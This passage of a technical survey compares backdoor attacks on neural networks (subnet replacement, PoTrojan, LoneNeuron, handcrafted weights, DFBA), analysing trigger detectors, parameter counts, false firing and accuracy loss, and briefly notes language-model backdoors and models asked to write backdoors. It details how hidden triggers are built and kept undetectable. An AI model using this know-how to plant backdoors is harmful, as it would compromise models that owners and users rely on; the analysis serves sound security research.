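Some hosts lost far more accuracy than the median. One ResNet-110 fell from 93.33% to 27.88%, where guessing gives 10%, and two others fell to 57.66% and 69.17%. The average drop for this architecture is 14.6 points, about four times the median. Seven hosts lost less than 8 points and three lost more than 20, and an attacker who cannot test the result would not know which group their host was in.

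The figures at the front of the paper are also better than the typical result. Qi and colleagues write there that replacing a one-channel path in a CIFAR-10 VGG-16 lowers clean accuracy by only 0.02 points, but that is the best of the ten hosts, and the median drop is twelve times as large. They also mention a loss of under 1% for VGG-16 on ImageNet, which only three of the ten random paths achieved. TrojanNet's drop on ImageNet was about 0.1 points, with a trigger for each of the 1,000 labels instead of just one.

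A face recogniser came closest to no loss. It identified ten people from the VGG-Face collection, with 300 to 500 pictures each, with 98.94% accuracy. Replacing ten random paths in the network gave results ranging from a gain of 0.21 points to a loss of 0.43, with a median change of zero. The reported accuracies all fit a test set of 470 images, in which each image accounts for 0.21 points. If the set was that size, the results range from one more correct answer to two fewer, and a true drop of half a point could easily go unnoticed. Still, a small loss is plausible because the host is a wide network that only has to tell ten people apart, so it probably has plenty of spare capacity.

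### Lost capacity and false firing

Qi and colleagues do not measure the two causes of the drop separately, but their ImageNet results allow a rough split.

For each ImageNet host, all ten runs used the same detector and test images. Because the detector is isolated, its output for a given image is the same wherever the attacker writes it. The loss from false firing should therefore be nearly equal in all ten runs, and the differences between runs must come from the paths that the host lost. If we also assume that removing a path never improves the host, false firing can account for no more than the smallest of the ten drops in accuracy, which is 0.58 points for VGG-16, 2.27 for ResNet-101 and 7.78 for MobileNet-V2. Lost capacity then accounts for at least 0.70 points of the median drop of 1.28 for VGG-16, 3.41 of 5.68 for ResNet-101 and 5.78 of 13.56 for MobileNet-V2.

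The same reasoning applies to the ResNet-110 that fell to 27.88%. The same detector lowered another ResNet-110's accuracy by only 1.36 points on the same test images, so false firing can hardly explain a loss of 65 points. The hosts differed only in the random seed of their training, which determines what each channel does. In this host, the overwritten channels must have been doing something that the rest of the network depended on. The architecture doesn't show which channels matter in this way, so an attacker who doesn't look at the host's weights runs this risk. An attacker who sets the detector by hand from the host's own values can avoid it.

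False firing barely lowers top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if any of the network's five best guesses is right, but damage to the host affects all five guesses. In MobileNet-V2 on ImageNet, the median drop was 13.56 points in top-1 accuracy and 9.31 points in top-5 accuracy, which again suggests that lost capacity caused most of the loss.

The width of the host explains much of the pattern. VGG-16's convolutional layers have between 64 and 512 channels, so a one-channel path takes up between 0.2% and 1.6% of a layer. The narrowest layers of ResNet-110 and MobileNet-V2 have 16 channels, where the same path takes up 6%.

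Shortcuts probably make this worse. In these two architectures and in ResNet-101, many blocks of layers add their input to their output, channel by channel. To keep the detector isolated, its path has to use the same channel at both ends of each shortcut, so the host loses that channel through a whole series of blocks. This may be why ResNet-101 lost more accuracy than VGG-16 even though many of its layers are wider.

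### Harder triggers need wider detectors

A fixed patch is an easy trigger because the same pixels appear every time. Qi and colleagues tried several other triggers on the ImageNet VGG-16, always replacing the first path in each layer.

Some of these triggers cover the whole image faintly. The attacker either blends 80% of the photograph with 20% of another picture (a Hello Kitty drawing or random noise) or adds the noise to the photograph at 20% strength. The success rates were between 99.1% and 99.6%, compared with 99.9% for the patch. Clean accuracy dropped by 0.88 to 1.26 points, compared with 0.73 for the patch. A very narrow detector evidently does not need a sharp-edged patch, as long as the pattern is the same every time.

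A physical object is harder to detect because its appearance changes with distance, angle and light. Qi and colleagues kept the training loss but replaced T(x) with a version that varies the trigger at random. They rotated the picture of the trigger around three axes, with five angles for each, which gave 125 views. In training they picked one of these views, scaled it to between 32 and 96 pixels, changed its brightness and pasted it somewhere on the image. This was difficult to learn with one channel, so they used two.

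With simulated triggers of this kind, the success rate was 85.81%. With real photographs it was 75%, or 21 of 28 pictures from seven scenes. With so few pictures, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 55% to 90%. The detector did work in some difficult cases, including a trigger seen through a beer glass.

The hardest trigger was a modified Instagram filter called Gotham, which changes the colours of the whole photograph and sharpens it. Even a three-channel detector could not separate clean images from triggered ones well. Qi and colleagues produced eight versions with different balances between attack success and clean accuracy by changing only the weight of the final link and the bias of the attacker's label.

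| Trigger | Width of detector | Success rate | Clean accuracy, first guess | Drop, first guess | Drop, best five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1 | 99.91% | 72.63% | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Physical object (simulated) | 2 | 85.81% | 67.17% | 6.19 | 1.04 |
| Filter, strongest setting | 3 | 92.36% | 63.01% | 10.35 | 1.66 |
| Filter, middle setting | 3 | 67.82% | 67.68% | 5.68 | 1.59 |
| Filter, weakest setting | 3 | 17.97% | 70.21% | 3.15 | 1.45 |

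The clean host has an accuracy of 73.36%. The weakest setting lowers this by 3.15 points, even though it misses four out of five triggered images. Raising the success rate from there to 38.45% lowers accuracy by another 0.66 points, or 0.03 for each point of success. Near the top of the range, between 89.51% and 92.36%, each added point of success lowers accuracy by 0.35 points, about ten times as much. By then, the detector cannot catch the remaining triggered images without also firing on many clean ones, because its responses to the two are so similar.

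The last two columns support this. Between the weakest and the strongest setting, top-1 accuracy falls by 7.2 points while top-5 accuracy falls by only 0.2. The host is equally damaged in both versions, so the difference comes almost entirely from false firing, and the detector in the strongest version must misfire on at least 7% more of the clean images. The physical trigger shows the same pattern, with a loss of 6.19 points in top-1 accuracy and 1.04 in top-5. Most of the loss came from the missing path with the patch, but from the detector's false firing with the harder triggers.

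Width matters because each layer of a one-channel path passes on a single map, a grid of numbers that shows how strongly one feature appears at each place in the image. The path can refine that feature from layer to layer, but it cannot carry two features and compare them later. One feature is enough to detect a fixed patch. A filter that darkens and sharpens a photograph and alters its colours is harder to detect, because ordinary photographs can have any one of these properties and only the combination indicates the filter.

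Qi and colleagues did not test a range of widths on each trigger, so these widths are not proven minimums. They also describe their training settings as ad hoc for each architecture. Results from their two papers suggest that better training can replace extra width. In the first paper, they attacked VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with a detector that had two channels in its last six convolutional layers, and reached an average success rate of 96.01%. In the second, a detector with one channel throughout reached 100% on most of the hosts, though the triggers in the two experiments may have differed. By my count of the layers, the narrower detector has about 150 parameters and the wider one about 300.

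### Two hundred working parameters

The number of working parameters in a one-channel detector follows from VGG-16's layers. In the first convolutional layer, the detector has one 3 × 3 filter for each of the three colours and a bias, which makes 28 parameters. In each of the other twelve it has a single 3 × 3 filter and a bias, which makes 12 × 10 = 120. An ImageNet picture has shrunk to a grid of 7 × 7 by the end of these layers, so the next neuron reads 49 numbers and has 50 parameters. The last neuron has one weight and one bias. The total is

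28 + 120 + 50 + 2 = 200,

plus one weight for the link to the attacker's label.

Isolating the path requires changing far more weights. In a convolutional layer with m input and n output channels, 9(m + n − 1) weights change, which gives the earlier count of 9,207 when m and n are both 512. In the first layer, only the detector's own 27 weights change, because the host still needs the image. The same method gives the counts for the remaining layers.

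| Part of VGG-16 | Working parameters | Overwritten parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 13 convolutional layers | 148 | 70,780 |
| First fully connected layer | 50 | 225,744 |
| Second fully connected layer | 2 | 8,192 |
| Output layer (the link) | 1 | 1,000 |
| Total | 201 | 305,716 |

The attacker changes about 1,500 parameters for every one the detector uses, and sets nearly all of them to zero. Almost three quarters of the changes are in the first fully connected layer, where each of the 49 numbers from the detector's channel connects separately to each of 4,096 neurons.

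The host that Qi and colleagues used has a few more parameters. Its accuracy of 73.36% matches the entry for VGG-16 with batch normalisation in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vgg*, while PyTorch's plain version reaches 71.59%. Batch normalisation rescales and shifts every channel, which adds two parameters per channel and brings the detector to 226 working parameters and the overwritten ones to 305,742. Each channel also stores an average and a variance, which the attacker has to replace too. In a finished network, the filter and bias could do this fixed multiplication and addition themselves, so the extra parameters give the detector no new abilities and 200 is the better measure of its size.

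For a detector with W channels in each convolutional layer and single neurons afterwards, the number of working parameters is

108W² + 89W + 3.

That gives 613 parameters for the two channels of the physical trigger and 1,242 for the three channels of the filter, with about 577,000 and 848,000 parameters overwritten, respectively. The patch detector has 200 parameters, fewer than the 361 of a single-label TrojanNet, although it reads the whole image and TrojanNet reads only sixteen pixels. It needs so few because a convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position. The physical-trigger detector also finds a trigger that moves around the picture, which TrojanNet cannot do without a separate recogniser.

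These counts help to explain the claim that the detector takes up less than 0.05% of VGG-16's "capacity", or about 69,000 of the host's 138 million parameters. The overwritten parameters make up 0.22% of the host, more than four times that limit, while the working parameters make up 0.00015%, which is below the limit by a factor of nearly 350. The claim first appeared in *Subnet Replacement*, where Qi and colleagues tested the smaller CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16. Only the working parameters fit the claim there too, at about 0.002% of the host or less, since the overwritten ones are roughly 0.4% to 0.8%, depending on the size of the host's last layers. "Capacity" must therefore refer to the detector itself and not to everything the attacker changes.

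The limit is still oddly generous, perhaps because Qi and colleagues compared the sizes of saved files, in which layer names and other bookkeeping can take up more room than 200 numbers. They do describe the detector as "byte-level" and the host as "megabyte-level". At the usual four bytes each, 200 parameters take up 800 bytes, while the host's file is 528 megabytes.

They make this comparison while conceding that their attack changes more weights than earlier gradient-based ones, and call the overhead moderate. But the detector's size does not answer that concern, because their own statement of the attacker's problem limits the number of weights that differ between the original and attacked networks. By that definition, the attack changes about 306,000 weights, not 200. An attacker who wanted several triggers with different labels would have to change that many again for each one and take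 another path from the host, whereas TrojanNet needs nine more parameters per label.

Even the number of overwritten parameters does not predict how accuracy loss varies between hosts. Many of MobileNet-V2's layers filter each channel separately and so have no links between channels to cut. A one-channel path therefore overwrites only about 20,000 parameters, a fifteenth as many as in VGG-16, yet the median accuracy drop on ImageNet is more than ten times as large. Wang, Lu and Li (2026) found a similar mismatch within one architecture in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, where language models edited a network's weights directly. Of the successful edits to a ResNet-18, the one that changed the fewest parameters lowered clean accuracy the most.

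## PoTrojan and LoneNeuron: detectors of one or a few added neurons

Subnet replacement lowers accuracy because it replaces a path that the host was using. Adding neurons instead avoids this loss, and PoTrojan and LoneNeuron need only one to three of them. Because so few neurons can do little on their own, both designs rely on the host's early layers to supply the detector's inputs and its later layers to turn the detector's signal into a label.

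### PoTrojan: a neuron for one picture

*PoTrojan* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2018) added neurons to AlexNet and VGG16, two classifiers trained on ImageNet. The trigger is one complete picture. The attacker runs it through the classifier, takes a weighted sum of one layer's outputs and stores it as a threshold, θ. The added neuron computes the same sum for every later input and compares it with θ.

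An ordinary neuron would also respond to sums larger than θ, so Zou and colleagues gave theirs a pulse function, which outputs 1 when the sum equals θ exactly and 0 otherwise. They first tried it in a toy network that converts four binary digits into a number from 0 to 15. The added neuron sums the digits and fires only when the sum is 4, which happens only for 1111. It lowers the network's output for 1111 from 14.922 to 13.922 and leaves the other fifteen outputs unchanged.

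Their second design has three neurons with step functions, which output 1 when the sum reaches a threshold and 0 when it is lower. The first neuron fires when the sum is at least θ, the second when it is at most θ + σ, and the third when both of the others fire. The detector therefore responds when

θ ≤ w·a ≤ θ + σ,

where a is the list of the layer's outputs, w holds the weights, and σ is the width of the window, which Zou and colleagues set to 0.0001. A window is more practical than exact equality, because two processors can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. But this window only helps if the new result is slightly higher. A sum just below θ does not set off the detector.

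The payload makes the next layer behave as if the host had received a different picture. If the attacker has a training picture of the target class, they run it through the host and record the inputs to the next layer. They subtract the inputs that the trigger picture produces and use the differences as the neuron's outgoing weights. When the neuron fires, the next layer receives the same inputs as it would from the target picture, so the host gives the same answer with the same confidence. An attacker without such a picture starts from the inputs that the trigger picture produces, adjusts them step by step until the host gives the target label a probability of about 0.99, and then does the same subtraction.

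With training pictures, the average confidence in the target label ranged from 20% to 99.7% in AlexNet and from 26% to 99.9% in VGG16, because the host already classified some of those pictures with low confidence. With calculated values, the average was at least 91%. Zou and colleagues conclude that the host outputs the target label whenever the detector fires. They report only confidences, though, and when the target label has 20%, another label could have more.

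### How large PoTrojan's neurons are

Zou and colleagues set all the detector's incoming weights to 1, so only its threshold depends on the trigger. A single-neuron detector placed after VGG16's first fully connected layer has 4,096 incoming weights and one threshold, and its payload has up to 4,096 outgoing weights. If the detector is placed one layer later, the payload needs only 1,000 outgoing weights, one for each label.

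The added "neuron" is much larger in a convolutional layer. Zou and colleagues found in their experiments that the outputs they had treated as single numbers were whole arrays, so they gave the added neuron an array of thresholds too. Each channel in VGG16's first convolutional layer is a map of 224 × 224 positions, which would require 50,176 thresholds. The payload is larger still because it contains a number for every neuron in the next layer, which in effect makes it a complete substitute picture in the form that layer expects. If the next layer is VGG16's second convolutional layer, the payload contains 224 × 224 × 64 numbers, or about 3.2 million.

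### Accidental firing and host error

Zou and colleagues chose five trigger pictures and built both kinds of detector for each picture at each of the 8 layers of AlexNet and the 16 layers of VGG16. Each of the 240 detectors fired for its own picture and for none of 1,000 other pictures. By the rule of three, the false firing rate of any one detector could be as high as 0.3%.

The true rate is probably far lower. If the sums for ordinary pictures were spread evenly over a range of 100, a window 0.0001 wide would catch one picture in a million. Zou and colleagues expected deeper layers to be safest, because different pictures can have similar low-level features but differ more in high-level ones. In their measurements, however, the sums for other pictures were farthest from the trigger's in layers 1 and 3 of AlexNet and layer 8 of VGG16. This does not refute their argument, because they did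 not correct for some layers having larger outputs than others.

PoTrojan also states that the trojan does not increase the host's error rate because it leaves the existing weights unchanged, but the paper does not report the accuracy of AlexNet or VGG16 before and after the attack. Its test on 1,000 pictures can only rule out a drop of more than about 0.3 points.

### Memorising one input or recognising a pattern

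Zou and colleagues admitted that PoTrojan responds only to specific inputs, and hoped that later versions would respond to features that could appear in many inputs. The attacker has to submit the exact picture chosen as the trigger, because even a small edit would usually shift the sum by more than 0.0001 and stop the detector from firing. A 100% success rate is therefore a much weaker result for PoTrojan than for TrojanNet, whose triggers work in any picture.

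Memorising one input is easier because the detector does not have to separate a pattern from its surroundings. It stores a checksum, a single number computed from the whole picture, rather than the picture itself. It would also fire for any other input that gave the same number.

Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, give this kind of attack a mathematical form with an ordinary ReLU neuron. They add to the host's output the term

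D·max(0, w·z − b),

where z is the list of features that the host computes for an input, w and b are the neuron's weights and threshold, and D sets the strength of the effect. The term is exactly zero for every input on one side of a flat boundary in feature space. The attacker needs one input whose features lie beyond the boundary, while all of the owner's test images, which the attacker has never seen, lie on the near side.

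This is likely when there are many features, because a slice near the edge of a high-dimensional ball contains a tiny share of its volume. An earlier guarantee put the chance of success at 1 − M/2ⁿ for M test images and n features, which is 99.995% for 50,000 images and 30 features. Tyukin and colleagues show that the chance can come arbitrarily close to 1 for any number of features if the attacker can find an input that accurately produces the required features. Their result covers a fixed set of test images and one trigger input, not a pattern that works in any picture.

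A detector can also be very small when its trigger can be put into any picture. In *LoneNeuron*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) consider a rule that adds up all the pixel values, divides by a number N and fires when the remainder equals a chosen value. The attacker adjusts pixel values until the remainder is right. The rule has only two constants, but it fires on about one clean picture in N. A larger N reduces false firing but requires larger changes. With N = 10,000, the attacker may have to change the total by 5,000. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so this change averages more than one step per value. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the same change is about one step for every thirtieth value.

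An ordinary neuron can also detect a trigger that is a visible patch. In *HAMLOCK* (2025), a single first-layer neuron takes the pixels as input, and its weights make it respond much more strongly to the trigger than to clean pictures. It can misfire when a clean picture contains a very similar patch.

### LoneNeuron: matching 32 binary digits

Liu and colleagues wanted a trigger that works in any picture but is invisible to people. They placed one neuron between the host's first convolutional layer and that layer's activation function. Its inputs are a fixed set of features, usually 32, where each feature is one number in that layer's output.

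The neuron uses only one binary digit from each feature, by default the sixth after the binary point. To find this digit, the program multiplies the feature by 64 and rounds down. The digit is 1 if the result is odd. For example, a feature of 1.40 gives 89.6, which rounds down to 89, so the digit is 1. The trigger is a secret string of 32 such digits, and the neuron should fire only when all of them match.

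A weighted sum is enough to check this. Suppose the weight is +1 wherever the secret string has a 1 and −1 wherever it has a 0, and the bias is 1 − m, where m is the number of ones in the string. A perfect match gives m + (1 − m) = 1. Each wrong digit lowers the sum by 1, so the ReLU outputs 0 if any digit is wrong. Liu and colleagues set their weights on the same principle, with a higher penalty for wrong digits.

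If the attacker chooses N digits at random, a given clean picture has a 2⁻ᴺ chance of matching them all. Liu and colleagues measured rates close to this. With 8 digits, they found between 36.9 and 39.5 false firings per 10,000 tests, depending on the image set, while the formula predicts 39.1. With 16 digits, they found about 0.15, as predicted, and with 32 or 64 digits they found none.

For 32 digits, the predicted rate is one in 4.3 billion, which is too low to confirm by testing. Liu and colleagues ran more than 400 million tests. If a quarter of these used 32 digits, the result shows only that the rate is below about 3 in 100 million. The prediction is also an average over random strings. The rate for one string could be much higher if many clean pictures match it at the places the neuron reads, for example in a corner that is always black.

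LoneNeuron can reach such a low rate because it checks many digits separately. Each additional digit halves the false firing rate and requires only a small change to one feature. The remainder rule could not reach this rate, because N would have to be larger than the highest possible pixel total.

### One string of digits, many pixel patterns

The attacker can flip the sixth binary digit of a feature by shifting the feature by at most about 1/128. The feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, so tiny changes to a few pixels are enough.

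There are many ways to make these changes. With a 3 × 3 filter and three colours, each feature depends on 27 pixel values. Liu and colleagues usually allowed each value to change by up to 3 steps in either direction on a scale of 256, which gives 7²⁷, or about 6.6 × 10²², possible changes to the patch. If four filters read the same patch, a change has to produce all four correct digits. About one in sixteen will do so if the digits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, which leaves roughly 4 × 10²¹ different pixel patterns with the same effect on the neuron.

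Liu and colleagues used a random search to generate 1,000 patterns for one picture in 0.3 to 2 seconds. They also asked students to compare pairs of pictures. The students marked 4.5% of the pictures with a LoneNeuron trigger as different from the original, compared with 4.3% of exact copies and 67.3% of pictures with a TrojanNet patch.

The detector recognises its trigger in any picture, but the trigger is fragile because every digit has to match. When Liu and colleagues saved triggered pictures as JPEG files, which discards fine detail, only about one trigger in ten survived. They found surviving triggers by repeated attempts, but the method still needs a digital file and would not work with an object in front of a camera.

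### From the neuron to the label

When the neuron fires, its output passes through a set of outgoing weights and changes the whole output of the first layer. If y is the original output, s the neuron's output and P the list of outgoing weights, the rest of the host receives

y + sP.

The host's later layers process this as usual and should output the attacker's label whatever the picture shows. P has no bias, so when s is 0 the host receives exactly y. Its labels and confidence then stay the same, unlike with TrojanNet's published merge formula.

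Liu and colleagues find P by training on triggered pictures to minimise

−log p_t + γ‖sP‖₁,

where p_t is the host's probability for the attacker's label and ‖sP‖₁ is the total size of the change. The first term rewards the wrong label, and the second keeps the change small, with γ setting the balance. All the training pictures contain the trigger, so nothing in this formula teaches the neuron to stay silent on clean ones. Its silence has to come from the incoming weights that Liu and colleagues derived from the secret string.

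Their descriptions of this training conflict. The overview of the attack says that the attacker "retrains the victim with adversarial samples", which would change the host, but the method and experiment sections say that they froze the host and trained only the added neuron. The accuracy figures support freezing, since all ten hosts have the same clean accuracy before and after the attack, to a hundredth of a point. Retraining would almost certainly have changed some of these figures. The host is therefore intact, and the false firing rate limits any loss of accuracy.

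Liu and colleagues tested a white-box version, in which the attacker has the original training data, and a grey-box version, in which the attacker has only the finished model. The white-box attacker adds triggers to 50 to 70 training pictures. The grey-box attacker uses random images, 200 of them for the larger hosts. Both versions succeeded every time on image classifiers, so P evidently does not depend on what the picture shows. Both need the host's weights, because the training measures how each change to P affects the label, whereas Qi and colleagues' attacker needed only the architecture.

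### Results on ten hosts

Liu and colleagues tested eight classifiers on five image sets, plus two networks that they call vision transformers.

| Image set | Host | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Small convolutional network | 99.42% | 99.42% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Small convolutional network | 98.41% | 98.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 92.59% | 92.59% |
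| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.51% | 56.51% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 69.76% | 69.76% |
| ImageNet | VGG-11 | 69.02% | 69.02% |
| ImageNet | EfficientNetV2 | 85.81% | 85.81% |
| LFW (faces) | Inception-ResNet | 99.80% | 99.80% |
| ImageNet | ViT | 81.07% | 81.07% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt | 83.62% | 83.62% |

The attack success rate was 100% in every row. The claim of no accuracy loss is convincing, mostly because the matching rule makes false firings so rare. At one false firing per 4.3 billion inputs, the chance that any of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images sets off the neuron is about one in 86,000.

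The success rate is less certain than you would expect from the number of tests. Each host went through 100 million tests, using 1,000 pictures, 1,000 secret strings per picture and 100 pixel patterns per string. But all the pixel patterns for a string give the neuron the same digits, so they repeat nearly the same test. If P fails, the picture is probably the cause, and with 1,000 pictures the failure rate could still be up to 0.3%. A variant that Liu and colleagues trained on only 25 traffic-sign images had a success rate of 99.7% to 99.8%.

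A vision transformer first cuts a picture into patches and multiplies each patch by the same weights. This step is a convolution, so LoneNeuron can be placed after it. Liu and colleagues attacked two implementations of ViT, which is a transformer. ConvNeXt, which they also label a transformer, is a convolutional network, and the paper they cite for it is titled "A convnet for the 2020s". Their evidence for transformers therefore comes only from ViT.

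Liu and colleagues also tried to make a speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2, change one word into another. Its ordinary performance did not fall, but the attack succeeded only 73.9% of the time on one set of recordings and 75.4% on another. They say they did not train the neuron aggressively in this network. That would make the failures a problem with the payload, since the neuron may well have fired without causing the host network to output the chosen word.

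### Counting LoneNeuron's parameters

The detector has 32 incoming weights and one bias, or 33 working parameters. In the traffic-sign host, the first layer's output has 32 channels of 30 × 30 positions, so P contains 28,800 weights. The printed program therefore adds 28,833 parameters, nearly all of them for the payload.

Liu and colleagues report 313 added weights for this host, which leaves 280 for P, or about 1% of the full number. They probably counted the weights after pruning (deleting those close to zero), since they mention that the attack still works every time when they remove 99% of the outgoing weights. For AlexNet, they report 5,267 added weights, while the unpruned design would have 193,633.

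In the traffic-sign host, LoneNeuron adds parameters equal to 0.06% of the host's own after pruning and about 5% without pruning. Liu and colleagues also compare their one neuron with TrojanNet's 32, but the unpruned LoneNeuron in AlexNet has about twenty times as many parameters as TrojanNet's 1,000-label version. It also forces only one label, and each further label requires another neuron with its own outgoing weights.

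The count of 33 also leaves out the step that extracts the binary digits. This step has no trained parameters, but an ordinary neuron cannot do it. As a feature rises from −4 to 4, its sixth binary digit changes 511 times. A single layer of ReLU neurons would need about two neurons for each change, or roughly a thousand per feature, although several layers could do it with far fewer. An ordinary neuron cannot compute PoTrojan's pulse function either, but three ordinary step neurons can. Both designs need few neurons partly because each uses an unusual operation.

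### What the host contributes

LoneNeuron's digits come from features that the host computes, which in the printed program are the outputs of four first-layer filters. In the traffic-sign host, each filter has 27 weights and a bias, so the detector uses 112 of the host's parameters. A stand-alone copy would have 145 parameters, still not counting digit extraction.

The borrowed filters contribute very little to detection. A filter may respond to edges or colours, but the sixth binary digit of its response contains almost no information about either. Random filters would probably work as well. Liu and colleagues also considered reading the last binary digit of the pixels directly, without filters, but rejected this because a simple network could pick out the triggered pictures with 99.8% accuracy. The first layer mainly scrambles the trigger so that its pixel pattern varies. Its exact weights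 matter only because the attacker designs the pixel changes around them, so the old triggers stop working if someone retrains the layer.

LoneNeuron only makes a fixed change near the start of the host, and every later layer helps turn that change into a label. If the neuron were connected directly to the score of the attacker's label, one sufficiently large outgoing weight would be enough, and the whole module would have 34 parameters. Liu and colleagues say a direct connection to the end of the network would be easy to train and always succeed, but they preferred the early position because a separate path to the output looks suspicious.

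A detector near the end of a network can use much more of the host's computation. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) rewrote seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last block of a language model, where the host has already processed the whole text. They observed no false firing in their tests on ordinary tasks.

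## Detectors set by hand in a trained model's existing weights

An attacker can also install a detector without adding neurons or training anything, by calculating its weights and writing them into the host's existing neurons. As in subnet replacement, the network's architecture stays the same. The loss in clean accuracy depends mostly on which neurons the attacker picks and how the new weights respond to ordinary inputs, and very little on how many weights change.

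### Handcrafted backdoors

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin built detectors out of neurons that the host could spare (*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, 2022). To find them, they set each neuron's output to zero in turn and measured the host's accuracy on about 100 images, restoring the neuron before testing the next. A neuron was a candidate if accuracy fell by no more than a chosen limit, which could be zero. They tested the channels of convolutional layers in the same way and found that manipulating any one of about 90% of the filters lowered accuracy by less than 5%.

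The attacker in subnet replacement had no such test, and one host lost most of its accuracy. But a test on 100 images can miss small losses. By the rule of three, a neuron whose removal changes none of the 100 labels could still affect up to 3% of images, and the losses from several neurons can add up.

Next, they look for candidate neurons that already respond differently when the trigger is present. They run the sample images through the host with and without the trigger and treat each neuron's outputs as two bell curves, one for clean images and one for triggered ones. The separation is 1 minus the area where the curves overlap. They keep the 3% to 10% of neurons in each layer with the largest separation.

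Even in these neurons, the curves overlap a good deal at first. Hong and colleagues therefore increase the weights leading into the neurons until the separation exceeds 0.99, and flip the signs of the weights if a neuron responds more to clean images than to triggered ones. Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by the same factor would not help, because it would stretch both curves equally. The weights on inputs that the trigger changes have to grow relative to the weights on inputs that vary for other reasons. If the two curves are equally wide, a separation of 0.99 puts their centres about 5.2 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them would then misclassify 0.5% of both clean and triggered images.

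They then lower each neuron's bias to cancel its usual output on clean images. This "guard bias" is meant to help the backdoor survive further training, but it also reduces the detector's response to ordinary inputs. Finally, they increase the weights connecting these neurons to the score for the attacker's label. Several neurons contribute to that score, so a stray response from one of them won't necessarily change the label.

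Convolutional layers allow a more direct method, because a filter responds strongly to a patch that looks like the filter. Hong and colleagues write the trigger's pattern into one to three filters of the first layer. They then run clean and triggered images through the changed layer and use the average difference between the outputs as the pattern for the next layer's filters. In deeper networks, they instead adjust the trigger until it separates clean and triggered images at some middle layer, and set only the later layers by hand.

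They tested 13 combinations of host and trigger on four tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces.

| Image set | Host | Triggers tested | Clean accuracy before | Drop in points | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 2 | 97% | 2 to 3 | 100% |
| SVHN | Fully connected | 3 | 81% | 0 to 1 | 96% to 100% |
| SVHN | Convolutional | 2 | 89% | 1 to 3 | 99% to 100% |
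| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 4 | 92% | 1 | 96% to 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1 | 92% | 0 | 100% |
| Faces | Inception-ResNet | 1 | 98% | gain of 1 | 99% |

The success rate was at least 96% in every case. The largest drop in accuracy was 3 points, and the median drop was 1 point. The accuracies are given as whole percentages, so a drop of 3 could be anywhere between 2 and 4 points.

Setting weights by hand did not preserve accuracy better than poisoning the training data. In the same 13 combinations, the median accuracy drop with poisoning was zero, although one poisoned network lost 7 points. Retraining probably lets the host network adjust to the detector, which a hand-edited host cannot do. The handcrafted attack's advantage is that it needs only 50 to 250 sample images.

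### Data Free Backdoor Attacks: one neuron per layer

In 2024, *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, by Cao, Jia and colleagues, removed the need for sample images as well. Its attack, DFBA, uses a path of one neuron per layer, or one channel in convolutional layers. Qi and colleagues trained a detector for such a path, while DFBA sets the path's weights with a few formulas.

The neuron in the first layer is the switch. The attacker picks it at random and sets all its weights outside the trigger's area to zero. The weights inside the area can stay as they are, because the attacker designs the trigger to fit them. Each trigger pixel is white (1) where the weight is positive and black (0) where it is negative, which produces the largest weighted sum that any patch can produce. The attacker then sets the bias so that the trigger gives a small positive output λ, by default 0.1. For any input x, the switch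 outputs

s(x) = max(0, λ − Σ|w_n(x_n − δ_n)|).

The sum runs over the pixels in the trigger's area, where w_n is a weight, x_n the input's pixel value and δ_n the trigger's. The switch therefore fires only when

Σ|w_n(x_n − δ_n)| < λ,

which means that the patch must be almost identical to the trigger.

Cao and colleagues illustrate the design with a 3 × 3 filter whose six positive weights add up to 2.4 and whose three negative weights add up to −1.3. The trigger is white at the positive weights and black at the negative ones, so its weighted sum is 2.4. With λ = 0.1, the bias is −2.3. If every pixel is off by 7 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, the weighted deviations add up to 0.102, which exceeds the allowance of 0.1, and the switch stays off. However, a pixel with a weight of 0.1 can take almost any value without using up the allowance, so the pattern that the switch detects can be smaller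 than the one the attacker stamps on the image.

Each later neuron in the path takes input only from the one before it and multiplies that input by a constant. At the end, the path adds its signal to the score of the attacker's label and subtracts it from every other score. With the default settings, the trigger raises the attacker's score by 100 and lowers the others by 100. All triggered images received the attacker's label in all ten networks that Cao and colleagues tested. Because of the amplification, even a tenth of the trigger's response would shift the attacker's score by 20 points relative to the others, so the switch has to output zero on clean images.

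When the detector does not fire, every neuron in the path outputs exactly zero. Cao and colleagues prove that the network then gives the same output as the host would with those neurons deleted. The missing neurons are therefore the only one of the two causes of accuracy loss in an overwritten host that remains. Installation is also simpler. Qi and colleagues had to cut the connections between their path and the host in both directions, but DFBA can leave the outgoing ones in place because they carry only zeros on clean images.

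The guarantee is only useful if false firings are rare. For pixels with independent random values, a 4 × 4 trigger, weights of at least 1 in size and λ = 1, Cao and colleagues calculate a false firing rate of at most 3.13 in a billion. The true rate under these assumptions is 65,536 times lower, because all the trigger's pixels are at the ends of the brightness scale and can deviate in only one direction. Neighbouring pixels in real pictures are far from independent, so tests on real images are better evidence. Across the ten networks, one of 185,260 clean images set off the path. In each of the two ImageNet hosts, none of the 50,000 images did.

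That zero is a stronger result than it looks, because a convolutional network applies the filter at every position, and the first layer of a ResNet-50 has 112 × 112 = 12,544 of them. If a match at any position can activate the path, the switch stayed off for more than 600 million patches. However, DFBA's switch is so strict that small changes to the trigger's pixels also keep it off. Raising λ makes the switch more tolerant, but when Cao and colleagues did this on MNIST, clean accuracy eventually fell because ordinary images began to activate it.

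The measured drops in clean accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Image set | Host | Drop | Host | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 0.98 | Convolutional | 0.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected | 0.29 | Convolutional | 0.54 |
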